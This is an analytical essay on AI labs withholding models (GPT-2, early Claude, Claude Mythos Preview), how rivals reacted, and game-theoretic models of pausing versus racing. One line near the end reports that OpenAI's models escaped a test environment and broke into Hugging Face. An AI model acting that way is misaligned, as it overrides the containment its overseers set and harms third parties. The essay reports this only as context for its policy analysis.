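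Without a reward, the example also has an equilibrium in which nobody reports anything. If laboratories expect the rival to treat any warning as the work of an advanced laboratory and pursue, they all stay silent, because the benefit of 0.75 is less than the 1 that even a less advanced laboratory loses to pursuit. With no warnings, nothing corrects that expectation. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile. A less advanced laboratory has more to gain from issuing a warning than an advanced laboratory does, so a sensible rival should guess that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced laboratory and keep to its schedule. Real companies may not reason so carefully, so an industry that has fallen silent could stay that way.

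Confidential reports to defenders can help avoid this problem. Suppose the benefit from a public warning is 1.4, and laboratories can also report privately for the same reward. A private report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. Of every 1,000 laboratories that find a hazard, 170 now warn publicly, up from 120, and another 70, all advanced, report privately. The chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from one half to one eighth, and accidents prevented per 100,000 findings rise from 120 to 565.

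Public warnings do not become a sign that a laboratory is less advanced. If they did, the rival would stop accelerating after seeing one, and advanced laboratories would go back to publishing them. All this assumes that private reports stay private. Leaks would give advanced laboratories less protection, and a leak becomes more likely as more companies need the information to repair their systems.

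The model also leaves out any direct information in a warning about a laboratory's progress. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview included test results, so competitors did not have to infer the system's abilities from the warning alone. A laboratory that wants to alert defenders without encouraging rivals could omit such results, but the warning would still reveal whatever the hazard implies about the laboratory's progress.

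These predictions reverse if the laboratory's lead is too large to catch. The rival then gains less from speeding up when the laboratory is more advanced, so signs of progress discourage it. Ding notes that advanced laboratories would then have more reason to issue warnings than less advanced ones, as in models where firms announce breakthroughs to make competitors give up. An advanced laboratory still could not invent a hazard, because others can check the evidence, but it could search harder for one to announce. The rival's response therefore depends partly on how far behind it thinks it is. It may speed up after a warning if it thinks the gap is a few months, but give up if it thinks the gap is years.

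## Withheld AI models and how rivals responded

Leading AI developers have withheld finished language models several times, citing safety. OpenAI did so in 2019, Google and Anthropic before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Anthropic again in April 2026. Each time, at least one other developer was only months behind. In Ding's model, a warning is most likely to make a rival speed up when the rival is that close.

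### GPT-2 and staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but held back the full model, the training code and data (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

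OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work and publish it. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what developers should publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and giving selected partners early access to the biggest ones.

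| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The partners used the time to measure risks that had only been guessed at. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. In the researchers' later tests, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size model's scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the published versions, though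 it acknowledged that the company could not know of every threat.

Some researchers had dismissed OpenAI's original decision to withhold the model as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF took no position on the decision, but it criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

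Other developers caught up quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters. None of these groups had published a full-size copy. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's restraint had some effect, although a few groups may not have wanted to give their work away.

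A full-size copy appeared before the end of the month. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling built it with about $50,000 worth of computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover's developers were withholding their own largest version, but they had shared enough code for the students to build the copy.

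OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was one reason the students copied it. They gave this reason themselves, and they would have had no reason to spend $50,000 on a copy if OpenAI had published the original in February. They also argued that withholding GPT-2 offered little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one group's decision to publish undid the restraint of all the others.

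Some developers copied staged release. OpenAI reported that the Grover team and Hugging Face had explicitly adopted similar approaches. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and remarked that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The matching size is good evidence of influence, because a company worried about misuse might have decided by itself to publish a small model but was unlikely to choose the same size by accident. It also shows how weak the norm was, because a developer that publishes whatever size is already public will publish bigger models as soon as somebody else does.

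By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, to give the field a complete example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

The precedent had a modest effect on later releases. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a paid service in 2020 and never published the weights (the trained parameters), even in stages. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before it published the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them 12 days after the online version appeared.

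### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had announced LaMDA in 2021 but let outsiders try only a limited version. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* recalls that months before ChatGPT's launch, a Google employee who had talked with LaMDA became convinced it was capable of sentient thought. Google spoke of safety and accuracy, but it also had a commercial reason to wait. That December, its executives told employees that false answers could damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. Any large company with a search business to protect might have done the same, so rivals could infer little about Google's intentions or the danger from its caution.

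Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people when it held back its first Claude model. In the summer of 2022, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a chatbot more powerful than anything he had seen before and chose not to release it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* dates the model's training to early 2022 and adds that Anthropic later said it had kept the model back for safety research. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei also said that a release might have started an arms race and pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive."

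The arms race started anyway, and the withheld model may have contributed to it. OpenAI had been considering launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Daily Sabah, rumors of Anthropic's project prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell his staff in mid-November 2022 to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others gave *Forbes* a different account in February 2023, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. They said OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in the fall to work on more specialized products. It returned to the chatbot in November because those products had not caught on inthe company and because tools like Stable Diffusion were drawing attention to AI. The two accounts are compatible, since a company whose other plans had stalled would have been more receptive to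 a rumor about a competitor. OpenAI's leaders would also have been reluctant to credit Anthropic with the timing of their greatest success. If the March plan was firm, the rumor brought the launch forward by three and a half months at most.

Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, so nobody at OpenAI could have taken its restraint as a signal or copied it. OpenAI had heard only about a competing product, and a rumor of an unreleased chatbot suggests that a competitor is about to launch one, which is a reason to hurry. If Anthropic had said publicly that it would not release its chatbot for six months, OpenAI would have had less to fear from waiting. But OpenAI might still have hurried, because it would have learned that Anthropic was leaving the market open.

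Releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would not have been any better at preventing a race. OpenAI would presumably have reacted then, so Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months. OpenAI was also holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and spent months testing before releasing it in March 2023.

Google and Anthropic stopped withholding their chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks later and opened it to users in March 2023, the same month Anthropic launched Claude. The evidence that OpenAI's release changed what Google and Anthropic did is much stronger than the evidence that their earlier restraint changed anything OpenAI did.

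### How "Decoding Intentions" read the delay

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, the report in which CSET applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. One of its three case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a long "system card" about GPT-4's risks, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They judged Anthropic more favorably, writing that it had waited until another company released a similar product and so had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have spurred. The Decoder quoted this passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

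"Decoding Intentions" classifies Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. One could equally call it a sunk cost, since Anthropic lost the chance to launch first when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Either way, the loss gave Anthropic no reason to keep holding back.

A more serious problem is that the delay was a costly signal only if Anthropic expected to lose by it, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be worth a fortune. Even OpenAI's Brockman told *Forbes*, "None of us were that enamored by it." Amodei may have been an exception, since Perrigo writes that he knew a release could bring fame and fortune. But observers who learned of the delay in 2023 knew how well ChatGPT had done, so they could easily overestimate what Anthropic had expected to give up. A 50-person company might also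 have struggled to serve millions of users. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but weaker evidence than it seemed after ChatGPT succeeded.

The paper caused a dispute inside OpenAI because Toner was on the company's board. *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes the *New York Times* on an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded her. Altman considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Senior leaders at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her.

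In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned after less than five days, and Toner lost her seat. The paper's role in these events is uncertain. The Decoder, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman had wrongly told some directors that others supported Toner's removal, and that he called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), thought the paper was a pretext and that Altman really wanted a majority on the board.

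Even so, the email shows that OpenAI's chief executive saw praise for a rival's restraint as a risk to his company's standing with regulators. That risk gives a developer a reason to look careful. It might hold back a model of its own, or it might only argue with whoever made the comparison. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI changed a release because of the report.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

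On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before similar models became common, which it expected to happen soon.

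Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to a chosen group. Eleven organizations joined it as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and set a price for use after that. It also published a 244-page model card for Mythos, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* identifies as the company's first for a model it did not offer commercially. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

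OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that a delay would give researchers time for discussion. Anthropic used its delay to get flaws fixed, and those fixes would last no matter who built the next model. With only a few months' lead, the plan could therefore do some good even if no rival held anything back.

Anthropic also gave outsiders more to check than OpenAI had. It described several flaws that software maintainers had since fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For many of the flaws not yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, which acts as a digital fingerprint of a document. When Anthropic later reveals the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company did not write it afterwards. This largely answers the objection that EFF raised about GPT-2.

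Anthropic's warning about Mythos could be accurate and still serve as an advertisement. Ding recounts that Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. The partners included some of the largest potential customers for such a model, and the announcement reported test results in which Mythos beat every other model at a range of programming tasks. The shortage of computing power that OpenAI described to its investors might have kept Mythos from the general public anyway. The flaws are still real, but withholding the model is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic believed it to be, and the repaired flaws are much better evidence.

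OpenAI started its trusted-access program for cybersecurity users in February, so Anthropic's later announcement can at most have led OpenAI to expand it sooner or further than planned. OpenAI may even have influenced Anthropic. Anthropic said in April that security professionals could apply to an upcoming verification program, and by October it had a version with three tiers of access, which included a newer Mythos model. Vetting individual users looks more like OpenAI's program than like Anthropic's original list of invited partners. But banks and software companies have long checked who is asking for sensitive tools, and both developers could have thought of vetting users independently.

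OpenAI's slower release of Astra in August was closer to what Anthropic had done with Mythos, but after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI had its own reason for caution. Anthropic's example was probably not the main cause, though it may have made the decision easier to explain to customers and investors.

Astra also gives a rough idea of how quickly a rival caught up with Mythos. A little over four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI raised the possibility that Astra was at the "Critical" level. That gap is an upper limit, because an earlier OpenAI model may already have matched Mythos. It is also too short for the announcement to have caused much of the progress, since every leading developer was already working on the general abilities behind Mythos's skill. Google, another rival, had permission to use Mythos from the start because it was a launch partner and sold access to the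 model through its cloud service.

Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the model had proved "beyond doubt" that AI systems were now strategically important to nations, and that many policymakers had become more open to acting. He welcomed a Trump administration executive order as an incremental step toward a greater role for government, but did not say that Mythos had caused it. He wanted to go further by requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block dangerous ones. He was also encouraged that Anthropic's peers were beginning to support policies it had advocated for years.

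Amodei had an interest in this story because it makes his company's warnings look correct and effective. But even he credited the model's ability with persuading people, not the decision to withhold it. The effects of the two are hard to separate because officials learned of both on the same day. A company that turns away customers is more believable than one that only warns of danger, so the withholding may have made some officials take the warning more seriously. But Anthropic had already been discussing the model's capabilities with American officials, who did not need to infer the danger from a press release. They would probably have reacted to a model this capable anyway, though if Anthropic had released it to everyone, they might have been reacting to actual attacks.

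### A response to news of progress

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how fast a developer can respond to a rival's progress. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumors on September 1, 2026, that two of the seven had been solved. They then ran a new internal model on all those still open. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together, solved Navier–Stokes by September 5, some 88 hours after the effort began. The company published the proof three days later.

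The rumor was wrong. OpenAI later connected it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a version of a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until it finished its own proof and contacted them. It had used an enormous amount of computing to try to match a result that its competitors did not yet have.

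OpenAI names two causes, the rumor and the sudden improvement of its new model, which had been in training since August 28. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumor may have changed only the timing and scale of the effort. According to Buckmaster, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and after hearing of his work it concentrated on a neglected part of the question, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI insists that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) explains that this matters to other scientists because they want to know whether they can safely use a developer's tools for unpublished research.

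OpenAI has a stake in how much it admits to having heard, but both sides agree that news of a competitor's progress changed what it did within days. No rival has given comparable testimony about an act of restraint. This is partly because OpenAI could respond easily. It had a suitable model, spare computing power and a published list of problems, whereas a developer that wanted to match Mythos might have had to train a new model for months. Still, OpenAI reacted so strongly to a vague rumor that it is unlikely to have ignored 244 pages about a competitor's best model.

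### What the rivals copied

| Model withheld | Did rivals withhold theirs too? | Did they copy the access arrangements? | When did a rival have something comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes, several research groups did for a time | Some published in stages | Within six months |
| LaMDA and Claude (2022) | OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, for its own reasons | There was little to copy | OpenAI had similar projects under way |
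| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | OpenAI slowed Astra's release, after its own incidents | OpenAI's program came first, but it expanded afterwards | Within about four months |

Rivals matched the capability every time. In most cases they were already working toward it, and the restraint neither caused nor prevented their success. The clear exception is the students at Brown, who set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it.

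The only good evidence that other developers copied the withholding itself comes from 2019. Copying was easier then because the groups that followed OpenAI were mostly research laboratories and young companies that lost little by publishing a smaller model, and OpenAI's published sizes gave them a simple rule to follow. By 2026 a developer that withheld its best model could lose a lot of revenue, and Anthropic's decision about Mythos gave rivals no such rule for the level of skill at which they should restrict a model, or for how long.

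The access programs fall in between. Both companies ended up giving vetted security professionals more access than they gave the public, and each could see what the other was doing. A competitor can adopt such a program more easily than it can refuse to sell at all, because it keeps some of its customers and can still claim to be careful.

These cases may also be unrepresentative of withholding in general. They are known because the developer announced its decision, admitted it later or failed to keep the model secret. When a developer shelves a model without saying so, rivals have no decision to imitate and, if the model stays secret, don't know to try to match it.

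## How one developer's pause changes the others' incentive to race

Even if rivals understand and believe a developer's reasons for pausing, the pause can backfire by making it more worthwhile for them to race. Economists first studied this problem in pollution, where one country's cut in emissions can give other countries a reason to emit more.

### When others undo part of a cut

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts a pollutant by more than its own economic interest requires. The pollutant, such as carbon dioxide, harms every country wherever it comes from. In Hoel's model, which Brandt (2003) restates in *Unilateral actions*, each country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own. Each extra ton cut brings less benefit and costs more than the last. Without a treaty, a country keeps cutting until the next ton would cost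 it more than it would gain.

Suppose two identical countries each gain $12Q - Q^2/2$ from a total reduction of $Q$, and a country that cuts $q$ itself loses $q^2/2$. If one country cuts $r$, the other does best to cut $(12 - r)/2$, so they settle at 4 each, for a total of 8. If the first country cuts 6 instead, the second does best to cut only 3. The total rises to 9, because the second country's smaller cut offsets half of the first's extra 2. The first country ends up 6.5 worse off and the second 7 better off.

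The second country has understood the situation perfectly. The air is cleaner, so its own last ton of reduction no longer pays. In general, for each extra ton that the others cut, a country changes its own reduction by

$$\frac{B''}{C''-B''}$$

where $B''$ (a negative number) is how fast the benefit of another ton falls and $C''$ is how fast its cost rises. The result always lies between −1 and 0, so others undo part of the cut but never all of it. Total emissions can rise only in a more complicated version, in which the countries go on to negotiate a treaty and the early cut changes the bargain. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government into cutting alone.

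One developer's pause gives the others less reason to wait if the danger depends on all developers' combined activity and grows faster than that activity. For example, if every developer releases a model that can find software flaws, the people who repair those flaws fall behind. If one developer holds back, the repairers have more time, so a second developer's release does less harm and that developer has less reason to wait.

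If the danger comes mainly from the single most advanced model, the comparison fails. A follower's progress then adds little danger until it takes the lead, so a leader's pause makes everyone safer for a while whatever the follower does. But a leader that is six months ahead can delay the most advanced AI by at most six months on its own, and by less if the follower speeds up. Hoel's model also leaves out competition. A developer wins customers by being ahead, whereas a country gains nothing by polluting more than its neighbor, so rival developers may undo all of a pause rather than only part of it.

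Hoel's result can also reverse if the cut carries information, as a safety warning does. Brandt supposes that emission cuts cost every country about the same, but only one country has paid to find out how much. If that country then cuts deeply, the others learn that cuts are cheap and cut more themselves. A developer that restricted a model to vetted users and kept most of its revenue might show its rivals that they could afford to do the same. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) similarly concludes that if a country's cut before treaty talks proves that it suffers badly from pollution, the others accept lower emissions in the treaty.

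Brandt warns that the country that moves first is likely to be the one most optimistic about how the others will respond, so it has probably overestimated their response.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competition and shared danger together. It examines pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to advance while a safety line rises at a fixed rate $g$. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays on or below the line. If that firm goes above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, $\lambda$, is the rate at which disaster strikes when the firm is above the line.

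Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of capability it adds and falls by a smaller amount, $\beta$, for each unit its rival adds. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger of a disaster.

In a simple example, time runs in years, and a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. The firms discount future profits at a rate $r$ of 0.3 a year, $\alpha - \beta$ is 0.2, and the safety line rises by half a unit a year. The hazard is the same everywhere above the line. Both firms start level with each other and exactly on the line. If both pace, moving only as fast as the line, their profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year without danger. In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, this is worth

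$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=\frac{1}{0.3-0.1}=5$$

If both race, their profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time, which is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}=\frac{1}{0.1+\lambda}$$

With a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing is worth 6.67, and two firms that care only about profit do better by racing than by pacing. With a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth 4, and they do better by pacing. The two options are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1, where the danger exactly cancels the extra growth.

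But this compares only what the firms can do together. Whether pacing will last depends on what one firm would gain by changing its own speed.

### Whether the rival will stop when it draws level

Under the paper's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. A leader on the safety line slows to the line's speed, and a leader above it may stop, sometimes after racing a little further. Once the firms are level, they move with the line, or wait for it to reach them if they are slightly above it.

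In this theoretical model, the firms reach a joint slowdown after the leader slows down and its rival races to catch up, though an outsider might conclude that the rival was exploiting the pause. The rival's race adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the most advanced AI model.

A strategy is in equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own behavior alone. When firms respond only to their current positions, whether a strategy is in equilibrium depends on two cutoffs, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. If $g$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2.

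| Hazard per year | Is it an equilibrium for both firms always to race? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No, level firms on the line will not pace forever |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.2 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point for joint racing. If a firm abandons joint pacing, its rival sees this at once and races too, so the firm gets the joint-racing payoff. That would raise its payoff from 5 to 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05, but lower it from 5 to 4 at 0.15.

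The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If this leader slows to the speed of the line, it gives up half a unit of capability a year while its rival gives up nothing. Its profit growth therefore falls by 0.2 a year, twice as much as when two firms slow together. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard greater than that loss.

Between the cutoffs, the value of a pause depends on what the follower does after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the leader is on the safety line, one unit ahead of the follower. If the leader slows to the line's speed, the follower catches up in two years.

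| What the firms do | Value to the leader, in multiples of its current annual profit |
|---|---|
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then pace | 4.25 |
| Both race throughout | 4.00 |
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then race | 3.70 |

Both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is and what the other stands to gain. The leader can still lose by slowing down, because it gives up its lead for only two safe years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a similar example in which a failed slowdown leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced immediately.

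A bigger lead can make a leader less willing to slow down. With these figures, a leader more than about 1.5 units ahead would rather race forever, because the follower would need over three years to catch up and the reward of joint pacing is too far in the future. This is the opposite of the common argument that only a developer with a comfortable lead can risk a pause.

Starting a pause late also makes restraint harder, because models already above the safety line remain dangerous during the pause. At a hazard of 0.15, two equally advanced firms will pause if the safety line can rise to their level within about a year. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing.

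If faster progress on safety raised the line by 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.08. Even at a hazard of 0.05, pacing would then be worth 7.14, compared with 6.67 for racing, and firms could sustain it. But racing would also remain an equilibrium, so faster safety research would make a joint slowdown possible but would not guarantee it.

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real hazard. The model also assumes that both firms agree on it. If one put it at 0.05 and the other at 0.25, the first would want to race and the second would want to slow down even if the other didn't. A pause doesn't speed up safety research in the model, although a real developer could move people and computing power to it. But some safety research needs the newest models, and a long pause would delay that work. The firms in the model also consider only their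 own lost profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if they considered harm to other people too.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can immediately see how fast the other is moving. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only at deployment, after a fixed lag. Both firms start out pacing, and each threatens to race forever if it finds that the other has cheated.

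A developer that cheats can now race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. With a lag of one year, it gains a lead of half a unit, which it keeps even if its rival then races forever. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but less as the lag grows. The paper's formula, with the same figures as before, gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
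|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 0.5 years |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.19 | 10.2 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Six months of secrecy is enough to undermine pacing when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Real lags between training and release can be that long, as when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

This version of the model assumes that hidden AI systems pose no danger until the firm deploys them. That is too optimistic, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a firm that cheats takes a bigger risk, but it also exposes a rival that has kept its word to that risk.

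The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting embedded evaluators. A firm that wants its rival to keep holding back has a selfish reason to show that it is not cheating. But the same evidence might reveal how far ahead the firm is and encourage the rival to try to catch up.

### How people responded in a simplified race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers evidence on whether real people would slow down when a rival does. Pairs of people recruited online played companies in a technology race, and the researchers analyzed 338 players' choices. In each round, a player who chose Safe moved one step and a player who chose Unsafe moved one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. Once the players had finished five rounds, the race had a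 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

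Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had predicted safer behavior at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain why the risk mattered so little. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race with the maximum risk at 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent chance of losing everything, but it raises a player's expected earnings to about 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie.

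The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe after seeing their opponent choose Unsafe rather than Safe. For someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move, this means choosing it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

The researchers had not planned the analysis behind this finding, and it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others. A second analysis allowed for this by giving each pair its own general level of risk-taking. In that analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were only about a third higher when the opponent had chosen Unsafe, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

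The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further behind, if anything, lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

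The experiment is mildly encouraging for a developer considering a pause, because players were no more reckless after an opponent's Safe move. But only winners could suffer a setback, and each player's risk came from their own choices, so an opponent's recklessness could not hurt them. The experiment therefore could not test whether fear of a shared disaster, which sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, makes people hold back.

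### Does a lone pause only hand over the lead?

Critics of a pause often argue that it would let a rival win. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a possible halt to superintelligence, quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China."

The clearest version of the reasoning is a model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organization. Two countries race to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gains $A$ and the other country gains a smaller amount $B$. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability $x$, which is less than one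 half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger.

Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore pays if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

Suppose the winner gains 100, the loser gains 40, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins 30 percent of the time. The left side is then 12. These are one country's payoffs when the harm from the danger is 8 and when it is 20.

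| This country's choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $c = 8$ | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerate, $c = 8$ | 74 | 62 |
| Baseline, $c = 20$ | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate, $c = 20$ | 62 | 50 |

When the harm from the danger is 8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does. When the harm is 20, each does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint can last once both have chosen it. But in both cases, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates loses 12 and gains nothing.

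That conclusion depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this as a simplification and say that changing it would change the countries' strategies. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 8 if one country accelerates and by 23 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get 50 by holding back and 47 by accelerating, so it would do better to hold back even without reciprocation. But if its rival held back, it would get 74 by accelerating and only 70 by holding back. Each country would do best by doing the opposite of the other, as in Hoel's pollution model.

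Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated decisions, with some chance in each round that nobody develops AGI. Until someone does, careful development may have a higher payoff than reckless development, which can keep both countries at the baseline. If the danger carries a penalty of 8, the payoff from careful development must be at least 0.44 higher per round when the chance of AGI arriving is 10 percent, and at least 4 higher when the chance is 50 percent. The two countries may therefore find restraint harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

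*The Selfish Moratorium* finds that the critics also assume losing control of superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. The essay summarizes *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winning state raced and zero if it paused. A pause therefore makes the world safer if the state that pauses still wins.

Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and the loser gets nothing. The paper's formulas imply that, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls only to 81 percent.

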